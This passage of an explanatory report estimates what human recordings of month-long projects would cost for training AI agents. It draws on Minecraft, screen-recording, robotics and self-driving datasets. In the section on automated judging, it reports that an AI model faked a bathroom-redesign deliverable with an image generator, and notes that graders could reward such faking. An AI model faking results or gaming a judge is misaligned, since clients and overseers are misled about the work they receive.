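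4. The inverse dynamics model went through these videos and labelled each frame with the action that the player had probably taken.
5. The team then trained a second model on the labelled videos by behavioural cloning.

Write o_t for the video frame at time t, a_t for the player's action at that time, and T for the last frame. The inverse dynamics model estimates

p(a_t | o_1, …, o_T),

the probability of an action given the whole clip. The behavioural cloning model estimates

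π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t),

which uses only the frames so far, because a model that is playing the game can't see the future. This makes its job much harder. If a menu appears in the next frame, the player almost certainly pressed the key that opens it. Before the menu appears, a model has to guess what the player wants to do.

The inverse dynamics model correctly identified 90.6% of key presses in recordings it hadn't trained on. Baker and colleagues found that it needed about a hundredth as much data as a behavioural cloning model trained on the same recordings.

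### What the Minecraft recordings cost

The contractors earned $20 an hour, so the 1,962 hours cost about $40,000. Those hours made it possible to label 70,000 hours of free video, about 36 for each paid hour. Paying people to play for all 70,000 hours would have cost $1.4 million at the same wage.

The team spent $160,000 on contractors. Of this, $90,000 paid for the roughly 4,500 hours of play used across all the paper's results. The other $70,000, more than 40% of the total, went on recordings that the team didn't use, either because the recording program had bugs or because they dropped the idea that the data was for. A project that commissions a new kind of recording should expect some similar waste.

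The team could also have spent far less. When they trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of data and used each model to label a small set of videos, using more than 100 hours of data hardly improved the results. They concluded that $2,000 worth of recordings would probably have been enough for most of their results.

### What the Minecraft model learned

Baker and colleagues tried several kinds of further training after the web videos. The last column gives the median time a proficient player needs to make the item.

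| Training | Most advanced item | Human time |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled web video | Crafting table | 50 seconds |
| Web video, then paid recordings of house-building | Stone tools | 2.3 minutes |
| Web video, then videos of the early game, then reinforcement learning | Diamond pickaxe | Over 20 minutes |

A model trained with reinforcement learning alone never even learned to collect logs reliably. The videos gave the other models enough basic skill to earn some rewards by chance and learn from them.

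The web-trained model was still far worse than the contractors, making 0.19 crafting tables an hour compared with their 5.44. The best model obtained a diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of its attempts, compared with 12% for people who set out to get one. That model needed about 14 billion frames of practice, or roughly 22 years of play at 20 frames a second.

The team also used paid recordings for a narrower purpose, commissioning about 420 hours of people building houses in the game for about $8,000. Fine-tuning on these recordings made the model produce 213 times as many crafting tables, compared with 2.5 times as many after fine-tuning on free videos of the early game. The gap is large, though the two sets differed in content as well as in how the team obtained them. This approach resembles EgoScale's, which follows cheap general recordings with a small amount of carefully matched data.

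### Eleven million hours of screen recordings

A San Francisco start-up has since applied the method to computer use in general. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes FDM-1, a model trained on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings. The company first trained an inverse dynamics model on 40,000 hours that contractors had labelled, then used it to label the rest. At the $20 an hour that OpenAI paid its players, 40,000 hours would cost $800,000 and 11 million hours $220 million.

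Standard Intelligence compared models trained on the contractors' recordings with models trained on the automatically labelled ones. The models trained on automatic labels did better on tests of mouse control and of operating an interface, but improved more slowly on typing and verbal tests. The company blames the slower improvement on labelling errors.

FDM-1 can shape a gear in the 3D-design program Blender and look for bugs in a mock banking app. It also steered a car around a block in San Francisco with less than an hour of additional driving data. These demonstrations suggest that skills learned from the recordings carry over to new software and to tasks outside the computer. However, the company ran the tests itself and doesn't report success rates for long professional tasks.

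It does claim that no earlier model had trained on long enough stretches of video to work as a colleague in fields such as finance and engineering. The model can take in nearly two hours of video at once, compared with six seconds for OpenAI's Minecraft model. A month of full-time work is still more than 80 times as long. Like people, an agent could keep notes instead of remembering every frame, but it would still need to learn which details will matter three weeks later.

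Smaller groups have built inverse dynamics models too. open-world-agents trained *Generalist-IDM-1B* on 267 hours of recorded play in 29 PC games. p(doom)'s *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts* infers keyboard and mouse actions from ten consecutive screenshots, which cover about two seconds.

The method works because so little can happen between two frames. Only one or two actions could explain why a letter appeared on the screen, but a programmer could get from Monday's version of a program to Friday's in thousands of ways. Even a perfect list of keystrokes wouldn't give the reasons for them. Inverse dynamics can therefore make any existing recordings of long projects usable, but it can't reconstruct projects that nobody recorded. Jiang and colleagues avoided this problem by having a model redo the programmers' work.

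### Paying for computer tasks

Other developers have paid for recordings of the tasks they want agents to do. In *OpenCUA*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) released AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 tasks on desktop computers. The team recruited people through crowdsourcing platforms and annotation companies, and had them install a recording program on their own machines. The team asked for tasks of more than 15 steps and encouraged complex ones that used several applications or professional features. The tasks averaged 18.6 steps, so most probably took a few minutes at most.

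A short task can produce thousands of mouse movements and key presses, so a program condensed the recordings into actions such as "click here" or "type this text". It then paired each action with a screenshot taken just before it. For clicks, it used a screenshot from before the mouse began to move, because a pointer already resting on a button would reveal where to click.

The team accepted recordings with mistakes, unlike earlier projects that required perfect demonstrations. An AI model compared the screenshots before and after each step to find errors. Training skipped the incorrect actions, but the reasoning of the model being trained could mention them in later steps, which taught it to notice a mistake and recover.

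A model fine-tuned only on recorded actions, from about 27,000 trajectories, completed just 4.4% of the tasks on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer use. Wang and colleagues then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write out reasoning for every action, covering what was on the screen, what had happened so far and why the next action made sense. With this reasoning, other improvements to the training and a much larger model, they reached 45.0% on a revised version of the test, then the best result for an open model. Too much changed between the two scores to tell how much the reasoning contributed, but in separate tests the team found that checking errors and reasons was an important part of the gain.

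An AI model can often infer from the screen why someone clicked a button in an 18-step task, but in a month-long project the reason may be a conversation from two weeks earlier that wasn't recorded. The people doing the work might have to explain their decisions as they go, which would slow them down and might change how they work.

*CUA-Suite* (2026) includes a newer collection, VideoCUA, which covers about 10,000 tasks in 87 professional desktop applications. It contains continuous video rather than one screenshot per action, but totals only about 55 hours, an average of 20 seconds per task. That is about seven working days at 160 hours a month.

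*CUA-Suite* says this is more than 2.5 times the size of the largest earlier open dataset, ScaleCUA, but the comparison is misleading. ScaleCUA has about 2 million screenshots, which *CUA-Suite* converts to 18.5 hours by treating them as video at 30 frames a second. If each screenshot corresponds to one action, and a person acts every three seconds, the screenshots would cover nearly 1,700 hours of work. Standard Intelligence's statement that the largest open dataset has less than 20 hours of video probably relies on the same conversion. Open recordings of computer work are scarce, but less so than these figures suggest.

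### How rarely anyone pays for a full day's work

Paid tasks that last a full working day are rare, even when the buyer only wants to time them. METR, a research organisation that measures the time horizons of AI agents, has skilled people attempt its test tasks to find out how hard they are. Its January 2026 update, *Time Horizon 1.1*, included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the other 26.

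Wages alone probably don't explain the shortage. At an assumed $100 an hour, hiring three people to do an eight-hour task would cost $2,400. Covering all 26 tasks would cost about $62,000, or somewhat more because some take longer than eight hours. The evaluator also has to find people with the right expertise who are free for a day or more. If they give up or get the task wrong, the evaluator has paid for the day without learning how long the task takes. A developer could still train on a failed attempt, but only if someone recorded it.

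## What a dataset of month-long projects would cost

No developer seems to have published a price for recordings of month-long projects, so any estimate must rely on assumptions. If one expert works on each project and half of the recordings are usable, 10,000 usable projects would cost about $320 million in pay. Large AI companies could easily afford that. Nobody knows whether 10,000 is the right number, though, and parts of the work would take months no matter how much a developer spent.

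### The basic estimate

The estimate rests on three assumptions:

1. One person works on the project full time for a month, or 160 hours.
2. That person earns $100 an hour, so each recording costs $16,000.
3. Half of the recordings are complete and good enough to train on, so each usable one costs $32,000.

The formula resembles the one for a robot-hour, without the robot:

cost per usable project = people × 160 hours × hourly pay ÷ share of recordings that are usable

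| Usable projects | Cost | Usable hours | Full-time experts needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $32 million | 160,000 | 170 |
| 10,000 | $320 million | 1.6 million | 1,700 |
| 130,000 | $4.2 billion | 20.8 million | 22,000 |
| 1 million | $32 billion | 160 million | 167,000 |

The two larger sizes match the number of demonstrations used to train RT-1 and the number of trajectories in AgiBot World. They show what it would cost to collect as many recordings as those robot datasets contain, and aren't estimates of how many recordings an agent needs.

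The assumption that half are usable is a guess, but it has some support. The founder of Objectways said about half of his contractors' household footage was usable, and OpenAI's Minecraft team spent more than 40% of its contractor budget on recordings it didn't use.

A month-long recording also has many chances to go wrong. The software might crash, or the expert might quit or do a crucial part of the work on another computer. If the chance of something ruining the recording is 1% each day, about 82% of recordings survive 20 working days, compared with 54% if the chance is 3%.

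### Pay, waste and teams

Mercor hires experts to train and grade AI models. According to Fortune (2026), it claims on its website to pay an average of $86 an hour, and its job postings range from $10 for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. Mercor's *AI Trainer Salary* puts the median for AI trainers across the United States at $25 to $33, and pay for the top earners at $100 or more. Someone who can run a month-long engineering or finance project would probably be paid near the top of these ranges.

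Buyers pay more than the expert receives. According to the investment research site Sacra, Mercor pays its experts 60% to 70% of what its customers spend. At that share, an expert who earns $86 an hour costs the customer $123 to $143.

The following table changes the assumptions one at a time, except in the last two rows.

| Assumption | Cost per usable project | Cost of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic estimate | $32,000 | $320 million |
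| Pay of $30 an hour | $9,600 | $96 million |
| Pay of $150 an hour | $48,000 | $480 million |
| Pay of $86 an hour, hired through an agency like Mercor | $39,000–46,000 | $390–460 million |
| Nine in ten recordings usable | $18,000 | $180 million |
| One in ten usable | $160,000 | $1.6 billion |
| Team of five | $160,000 | $1.6 billion |
| Staff prepare every recorded hour by hand at $70–100 | $54,000–64,000 | $540–640 million |
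| Pay of $30 and nine in ten usable | $5,300 | $53 million |
| Team of five, pay of $150 and one in four usable | $480,000 | $4.8 billion |

The range for preparation by hand comes from an unnamed industry expert's price for preparing video of people at work. Nobody knows whether recordings of office work would cost more or less to prepare. The table leaves out recruitment, software licences and project expenses such as laboratory supplies.

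Waste and team size affect the cost more than pay does, and their effects can multiply. If each member of a five-person team has a 1% chance per day of a recording fault, and one missing recording spoils the project, only 37% of projects would be usable. A usable team project would then cost about $219,000, 11 times as much as a usable solo project with the same fault rate. This is a pessimistic case, because a developer could still learn something from an incomplete recording. Even so, large projects are likely to be both the most interesting and the most expensive to record.

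The supply of experts would limit the largest datasets. Mercor says it pays out about $2 million a day, which buys about 23,000 hours at its average rate. At that rate of work, recording enough for 10,000 usable projects would take about four and a half months, 130,000 would take nearly five years, and a million would take 38 years. Fortune reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, but some work only 10 hours a week, and much of the work consists of grading an AI system's attempts at small tasks such as drafting a legal brief. Few of these contractors have agreed to have a whole month of their work recorded.

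### Compared with AI spending

These costs are small next to what the largest technology companies spend on data centres and equipment. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft have planned for 2026 and gets $720 billion to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. At that rate, 10,000 projects would cost as much as the companies spend in four hours, 130,000 as much as they spend in two days, and a million as much as they spend in 16 days.

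The comparison shows that the money exists, but a company might not choose to spend it on recordings. A data centre can support many products and earn rent for years, whereas nobody knows what a set of recordings is worth until a model has trained on it.

The companies also have less cash to spare than their spending suggests. Chittum (2026) reports in *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after running the business and paying for investments, was minus $42.4 billion over the past year. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, puts the combined figure for Google, Meta and Amazon at minus $45.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with plus $36.4 billion a year earlier. A $320 million dataset would hardly affect these totals. To justify a $32 billion one, a developer would need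 strong evidence that it works, which it could get by buying a small dataset first.

### Why hours mislead

The million robot trajectories in *AgiBot World Colosseo* total 2,976 hours, only enough time for about 19 month-long projects. Robot datasets have grown a great deal since then. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (Guo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports training on more than 100,000 hours of real-world trajectories, but even that equals only about 625 projects.

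In the basic estimate, a usable hour of expert office work costs $200, less than an hour of teleoperation from Encord. The total is still high because each recording is so long. A million usable projects would take 160 million hours, about 54,000 times as many hours as AgiBot's million trajectories.

Counting projects, on the other hand, can understate how much there is to learn from them, because a month of work contains many smaller demonstrations. A programmer might fix 50 bugs along the way, and each fix is a short demonstration, but current models can learn to fix bugs from far cheaper data. The reason to pay for a whole month is to record decisions whose effects last for weeks, such as when to abandon a design or what to leave out to meet a deadline. If a project contains about 30 of these decisions, which is only a guess, 19 projects would supply 570 examples, still a tiny number compared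 with AgiBot's million.

### Calendar time

Because projects can run in parallel, a developer that hires 20,000 people at once can have 10,000 usable recordings about a month after they start.

A single AgiBot station can record about 200 clips a day, so the company could test small batches and correct its operators' instructions quickly. Someone recording a month-long project can check on the first day that the software is working, but may not discover until the end of the month that the recordings omit people's reasons for changing their plans. A second round then takes another month.

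AI agents can practise short tasks even faster. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward based only on the outcome. In each round, the agent attempted 90 tasks 32 times each, and training then updated the model. The experiment ran 90 rounds, a total of 259,200 attempts, in 42 hours, or 28 minutes per round. If each round had taken a month, the experiment would have lasted seven and a half years.

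The practice used about 2,690 hours of processor time, which would cost roughly $8,000 at an assumed $3 an hour. That is half the pay for recording one month-long project.

Seven and a half years is probably too pessimistic for agents, because they can work faster than people. An agent that did a month of human work in two days could finish 90 rounds in six months, though it would still have to wait for things outside its control, such as a laboratory experiment or a client's reply. A developer may also need far fewer than 90 rounds. Tesla's team went through seven while developing its triggers, and seven rounds of a month each would be a tolerable delay.

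Recordings of people also stay useful longer than corrections do. A good demonstration can train later models, as DROID's did, but a correction responds to a particular model's mistake and may be of little use to a later model that makes different ones.

### Correcting from saved midpoints

If the developer saves copies of the agent's files, messages and notes as it works, an expert can correct the agent by opening the copy from just before it went wrong and continuing from there, instead of starting from the beginning. This is a version of DAgger in which the expert skips the parts the agent already does well.

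Suppose the expert spends two days reading what the agent has done and then three days recording a better way to continue. At $100 an hour, this costs $4,000 and takes a week, a quarter of the money and time needed for a full project. Different experts could correct different weeks of the same project at the same time.

With robots, it is easy to tell whether such a correction worked. For example, one task in the dataset of corrections AgiBot released in September is inserting an Ethernet cable, and a person can see within seconds whether the plug has gone in. No one seems to have published a test of the same approach on month-long agent projects, and it would probably fail in several situations.

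Checking a correction may take weeks. If an expert goes back to the first week and chooses a different database, the developer may not learn whether the new choice was better until somebody has done the remaining three weeks of work. Sometimes the expert will be confident enough that nobody needs to check. But experts are likely to disagree about the hard decisions, which are the main reason for buying the data.

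A saved copy also restores only what was on the computer. It can't make a client forget a disappointing first version or undo a chemical reaction. Midpoints should therefore work best for software projects with few outside users, and worst for projects that depend on negotiation or physical experiments.

Saved midpoints also go out of date. Once an agent has learned to plan the first week better, it reaches the third week with different code and different problems, and the developer has to run it from the start to find them. Saved midpoints can therefore reduce the number of full-length rounds but not eliminate them.

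### Recording work that someone already pays for

A company that records its own employees, as Meta did, pays extra only for capturing the work, cleaning the recordings and getting people's consent. No prices for these are published, so all the figures in this table are assumptions.

| Extra cost | Assumption | Cost per person per month |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Software and storage | $100 |
| Cleaning | 16 hours of a reviewer's time at $50 an hour | $800 |
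| Consent | A bonus of $10 for every hour recorded | $1,600 |
| Total | | $2,500 |

If half of the recordings were usable, each usable project would cost $5,000. The share may well be lower, because employees switch between projects and nobody plans their work around the recording. If one in four were usable, each usable project would cost $10,000, and a dataset of 10,000 would cost $100 million. Logging would still cost less per usable project than commissioning one for $32,000, as long as at least about one recording in 13 was usable.

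Cleaning is the least certain of these costs. If staff had to clean everything by hand, at the earlier table's $70 to $100 per recorded hour, a month of recordings would cost $11,000 to $16,000 to clean. If only one in four recordings were usable, logging would then cost about as much as commissioning the same data. The company could keep most of the saving from logging by discarding unusable recordings before cleaning the rest.

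Consent is hard to price because some people will refuse any bonus an employer is likely to offer. If each member of a five-person team has an 80% chance of agreeing, all five will agree only about a third of the time. An employer can avoid paying the bonus by making recording compulsory, but Meta's paused programme shows that it can lose the goodwill of its staff by doing so.

The recordings also have to cover the right kinds of work. An AI company can record a lot of software engineering, but it employs few hospital administrators or structural engineers. It would have to buy recordings of their work from other employers, who would charge for the risk of exposing their clients' secrets. Commissioned projects cost more, but the AI company can choose the subject and ask experts to explain their decisions as they work.

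Old project records are cheaper still, because nobody has to wait a month for them. But the trajectories that Jiang and colleagues built from old software changes averaged only about 85,000 tokens. A person could read that in four or five hours, so their results don't show whether the method works for month-long projects.

### How many projects an agent needs

The number of projects affects the total cost more than any other assumption. In robotics, pretraining (general training before a model learns a particular task) has greatly reduced the number of demonstrations each new task needs.

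The most careful evidence comes from *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), from the Toyota Research Institute. The researchers pretrained robot models on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, including more than 500 tasks the institute recorded itself. They then fine-tuned the models on new tasks and compared them with models trained from scratch on each task. The people running the real-world trials didn't know which model was controlling the robot.

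In simulation, the pretrained models needed less than 30% of the task-specific data to do as well as the models trained from scratch. When a real robot set a breakfast table, a pretrained model fine-tuned on 15% of the demonstrations beat a model trained from scratch on all of them. The model trained from scratch never finished the task, however, which makes the result less impressive.

The amount of pretraining mattered most when there were few demonstrations of the new task. With 15% of the task data, results improved steadily as the researchers added pretraining data, but less pretraining could be enough when task data was plentiful. A developer that pretrains on cheap general data may therefore need to buy fewer expensive demonstrations.

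Other robotics groups report needing very little new data:

- Google DeepMind (2025) says its Gemini Robotics On-Device model can adapt to new tasks with as few as 50 to 100 demonstrations.
- Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* says the successor can adapt to a completely new robot with fewer than 200 examples.
- Kowshik, Venkataraman and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt*, started from a single demonstration of each task.

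Google's figures are company claims. Kowshik and colleagues found that one demonstration was enough for a pretrained model to attempt roughly the right movements, but in some tests it succeeded less than 5% of the time. Practice then made it more reliable, which took about six hours on a real two-armed robot. Tasks that required a new way of handling an object remained difficult. A similar recipe for a month-long project might need only one recording, but it would also need a great many attempts, each a whole project.

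There is similar evidence from AI agents. In *LIMI*, Xiao, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on 78 examples of software development and research tasks. It scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of such work, and did better than models trained on 10,000 other examples. Seventy-eight month-long projects would cost only $2.5 million. But *LIMI*'s examples averaged 42,400 tokens, about two hours of reading, so they were much shorter than a month-long project.

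*Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* reports that its model beat a rival built on the same base model by 3%, with less than a tenth as many training trajectories. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* found that agents were more reliable when trained on all the short trajectories and then on a well-chosen half of the long ones, instead of all the long ones. A developer would still have to pay for all the long trajectories if it could identify the better half only after people had recorded them.

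### Why the number remains open

These results measure how much data a new task needs after a model has trained on many similar tasks. No comparable collection of month-long projects exists. Models have trained on a great deal of text and many short tasks, and this may be enough preparation. If it isn't, the first large set of projects would have to provide the general training, and its size might be closer to AgiBot's million trajectories than to Google's 100 demonstrations.

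*RoboCasa365* (2026) pretrained a robot model on simulated kitchen tasks, using 411 hours of human demonstrations and 1,615 hours of synthetic data. With no further training, the model succeeded more than 40% of the time on basic tasks but did very poorly on tasks that combined several steps. Further training on the target tasks helped, and pretraining reduced the data needed for it. An agent that is good at day-long tasks may likewise need extra demonstrations to learn how to combine them into a project.

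Even a reliable number of demonstrations per task wouldn't give the total, because it has to be multiplied by the number of different kinds of project. At $32,000 per usable project, the possibilities are:

| Projects needed of each kind | 10 kinds | 100 kinds | 1,000 kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $320,000 | $3.2 million | $32 million |
| 100 | $32 million | $320 million | $3.2 billion |
| 1,000 | $320 million | $3.2 billion | $32 billion |

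It's unclear what counts as one kind of project. Building a payment system and building a photo-sharing app might be one kind or two, depending on how well a model applies what it learns from one to the other. If lessons carry over easily between trades, a few kinds might cover most office work, but otherwise there could be thousands.

A developer could find out more by running a pilot. It could buy 200 usable projects in one trade for $6.4 million, train models on 25, 50, 100 and 200 of them, and see how quickly the models improve as the number of projects grows. It would also have to set aside other month-long projects for testing and find experts to judge the results. If the models trained on 200 projects still failed every test, the developer wouldn't know whether it needed 400 projects or 40,000.

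## What the cases share and whether they predict the agent case

The robot and car cases show what developers did when paid demonstrations were too slow or too expensive to collect in bulk, but we can't determine from them how many month-long projects an agent needs.

| Case | Who paid | What they paid for | Time taken | What later supplied most of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | Google | 130,000 demonstrations | 17 months | A pool of over a million trajectories from 34 laboratories |
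| DROID | 13 institutions | 350 hours of teleoperation | 12 months | Larger mixtures that include it |
| AgiBot World | AgiBot | 2,976 hours of teleoperation | Six to nine months | Teleoperation, with some of the robots' own attempts |
| Generalist | Generalist | Over 500,000 hours from devices that people wear | Nearly half of it in five months | The same kind of recordings |
| Physical Intelligence | Physical Intelligence | Tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations | Unclear | Still demonstrations |
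| Ambi | Warehouse customers | Parcel sorting | Four years for 200,000 hours | The same paid work |
| Waymo | Google, then Waymo | At least 447,000 hours of human driving | Since 2009 | Simulation and other road users |
| Tesla | Customers | Cars to drive | Four months for seven rounds of triggers | Customers' cars |
| Minecraft model | OpenAI | 1,962 hours of play | Unclear | 70,000 hours of web video |
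| FDM-1 | Standard Intelligence | 40,000 hours of labelled screen recordings | Unclear | Part of an 11-million-hour collection of recordings |
| Employee logs | Meta | Its staff's ordinary work | Two months | Nothing, because Meta paused the programme |

Several of these cases went through the same three stages:

1. A developer paid for demonstrations to get a system working at all.
2. A cheaper source then supplied most of the data.
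3. The developer kept buying a small amount of expensive data that closely matched the task.

### How well the pattern fits

OpenAI's Minecraft project went through all three stages, and the third used paid recordings of people building houses. Standard Intelligence repeated the first two on a much larger scale.

The companies that record people instead of robots fit the pattern less well, because their cheap source of data still costs money. At the $5 to $20 an hour that collectors earn, Generalist's 500,000 hours would cost $2.5 million to $10 million in wages. AgiBot probably spent $300,000 to $2 million on the operators and robots for all of AgiBot World. Cheaper data can therefore increase a developer's total spending, because it becomes worth buying much more of it. The third stage is clear in EgoScale, which followed nearly 21,000 hours of rough video with about 54 hours of carefully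 matched recordings.

Waymo paid for a lot of human driving, and it gets far more data from simulation and from filming other road users. But it also needed a huge number of ordinary miles to prove that its cars are safe, a need that has no equivalent in the three stages.

Tesla and Ambi skipped the first stage. People bought Teslas because they wanted to drive them, and Ambi trained its first grasping models in simulation.

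Physical Intelligence and AgiBot are the main exceptions to the second stage. Most of their data still seems to come from paid operators, and the robots' own practice adds little by comparison. Both companies are young, so a cheaper source may still replace the operators, or there may be none that works as well. Meta paused its logging before it published any results, so its case is not evidence for or against the pattern.

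The cases support the third stage best. Almost everyone with a large, cheap source of data has also wanted a small set that matched the task, whether robot demonstrations, corrections or paid recordings. The sample favors successes, though, because a company that never found a cheap source and ran out of money would be unlikely to publish a paper about it.

The cheap sources also all drew on things people were already doing in huge quantities, such as driving, cooking and posting Minecraft videos, and a camera could capture most of what mattered. People also run huge numbers of month-long projects, but much of what matters in those projects happens in meetings, private messages and people's heads.

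### What agents have that robots lacked

In *Agents are Robots Too* (2025), Jesse Hu compared the state of agents to that of self-driving in 2015. Hu has worked on data and evaluation at Waymo and on datasets for coding agents at Abundant, which benefits if AI laboratories find the comparison convincing. Waymo first took the driver out of its cars in 2017 and reached a million driverless miles in early 2023. On the same timetable, agents would start doing narrow jobs unattended in 2027, and unattended agents would still be rare in the early 2030s.

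This may be too pessimistic, because agents avoid several problems that robots had. An agent uses the same screen and keyboard as a person, so there is no embodiment gap. Hu adds that software is convenient to learn from because its actions are predefined and their results are visible, although work that needs the whole desktop is harder to capture. But Waymo's programme took well over a decade even though cars had much the same advantage. Software can operate the same steering and brakes as a driver, and modern cars already record steering and braking.

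An agent may also see a command's output later than the programmer did. A programmer watches the output as it arrives and may cancel the command after ten seconds. Hu points out that many agents see nothing until the command finishes. Such an agent can't copy the programmer's decision to cancel, however many times it appears in the recordings.

Developers can start a thousand agents from identical copies of a software project, but someone has to put the objects back after every robot attempt. Expensive hardware also keeps robots out of most paid work. Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026) estimates that robots can do three-quarters of the physical tasks in American jobs, mostly in limited settings, but are cheap enough to compete with people on only 0.3% of job tasks. If prices keep falling at past rates, that share will take 40 years to reach 10%. Robotics therefore has few data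 flywheels partly because robots cost too much, which isn't a problem for agents.

Language models also start with broad knowledge. In a 2025 interview with Andrej Karpathy, who led self-driving at Tesla from 2017 to 2022, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described this as an objection to the self-driving analogy. The objection is that much of the decade spent on self-driving went into getting cars to recognise their surroundings and respond sensibly to anything unusual. Today's models can do much of that from the start, so moving an agent into a new line of work might be like taking a working self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much ability the models really start with, since they still make plenty of mistakes.

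Hu's account of the industry also counts against the objection. He says that between 2017 and 2020 companies concentrated on recognising objects and wrongly assumed that driving around them would be fairly easy. Waymo's ChauffeurNet experiment supports him, because the model still hit parked cars when trained by imitation alone, even though its map already marked every vehicle.

More recent evidence favours the objection. In November 2026 Anthropic claimed that its general model Claude Fable 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly trained for. In the announcement, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Anthropic also said that the model beat most systems built specifically for robots on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) gives its score as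 64.9%, compared with 29.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic ran the test itself, and success in simulation doesn't guarantee success with a real robot. But if the result holds up, general training has replaced a good deal of task-specific data in a field where that data was very scarce.

Agents also don't face the chicken-and-egg problem that Pathak described for robots, because people already use them for paid work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices in October. This use produces a lot of logs, and Hu recommends using them to make simulated tests more realistic, as self-driving companies do. However, the logs mostly record the agent's own work, like the miles that Tesla's software drives, and contain demonstrations only where a person steps in. The logs will also contain few month-long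 projects until agents are nearly good enough for people to trust them with one.

### Slow feedback and other people

In other ways, agents may be harder to train than robots. A usable month-long project costs about $32,000 on the basic estimate and produces one trajectory, while a busy robot station produces 200 clips a day.

The outcome of a long project is also known late. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, says the method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm. Choosing a new research direction is an example.

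Even finished work can be hard to check. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance projects, such as product designs and animated advertisements, and people judge whether a client would accept the result. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes an attempt to replace these people with an AI agent that opens and inspects the files. The researchers adjusted this automated judge until its overall acceptance rate on four older models matched the human rate, then tried it on two newer models.

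| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 faked the final picture with an image generator, while its 3D model was a crude, untextured shape. A judge has to open the 3D model to notice. A developer who trained agents against a judge that saw only the picture could reward them for faking. This is a problem for most methods that avoid human demonstrations, because they depend on software that can tell good attempts from bad ones.

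Many projects also involve other people, whom a developer can't reset. Hu gives the example of an agent that joins a workplace where Slack conversations are already under way. If the agent annoys a client in the first week, the client will still be annoyed when the agent tries again. Waymo's cars deal with people too, but most encounters on the road last seconds, and the company has an enormous number of recordings to simulate traffic from. Nobody has published a comparable record of how clients and colleagues behave over a month. A language model could play the client in practice runs, but it would have to imitate realistically how clients forget things, change their minds and lose patience.

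### The march of nines

Karpathy's comparison with self-driving is mainly about reliability. He told Patel that a Waymo car gave him a perfect ride around Palo Alto in about 2014, and that he thought the technology was very close. He calls what followed a "march of nines". A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% has two, and each further nine takes the same amount of work. He thinks his team got through two or three nines in his five years at Tesla.

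A long project needs a lot of nines because there are so many chances to fail. Suppose a project has n steps and the agent has a chance q of making a fatal mistake at each one, independently of the others. Then

chance of finishing = (1 − q)^n.

For an even chance of finishing, q has to be about 0.69 / n.

| Steps in the project | Failure rate allowed at each step | Nines needed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.7% | 1.2 |
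| 100 | 0.69% | 2.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.069% | 3.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.0069% | 4.2 |

An agent needs one more nine of reliability at each step to finish a project ten times as long with the same success rate. If each nine takes the same amount of work, the length of project it can finish grows exponentially, tenfold with each nine. On these assumptions, the march of nines, which Karpathy offers as a reason to expect slow progress, also predicts the kind of steady doubling that METR has measured. At one doubling every four months, the rate that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, a nine takes about 13 months, compared with 20 to 30 months at Tesla. Raising an agent's success rate on the same project from 50% to 90% would take most of another nine, or about 11 months.

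The calculation treats every mistake as impossible to recover from, but an agent that notices its mistakes can repair many of them. It also assumes that the pace continues.

How many nines of reliability a job needs depends on how much harm a mistake can do. Patel noted that human drivers make a serious mistake only about once every seven years, and that a coding agent held to that standard would be much harder to release. Karpathy thinks production software needs comparable reliability, because one error can expose the Social Security numbers of millions of people, but he exempts casual programming. He also said that self-driving was far from finished, partly because so few cars were in service. That last point is already dated, since Waymo's total driverless miles more than doubled between September 2025 and June 2026.

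The march of nines is weak evidence that developers must buy more demonstrations. Physical Intelligence, for example, made its robots more reliable mainly through practice and corrections. Agents may well take years to become reliable at long projects even with plenty of demonstrations.

### Time horizons

METR's 50% time horizon rose from about 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, to at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. In that time, no developer announced a large collection of recorded multi-week work. Agents seem to have learned to do longer tasks without one, although developers rarely disclose their training data and may have bought recordings privately.

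This is good evidence that developers don't need month-long recordings to train agents for tasks of up to a day or so, but much weaker evidence about longer work. If the argument for a slowdown is right, trouble should appear only once tasks run past about a day. METR calls measurements above 16 hours, or two working days, unreliable with the tasks it had at the time, most of which were self-contained software work.

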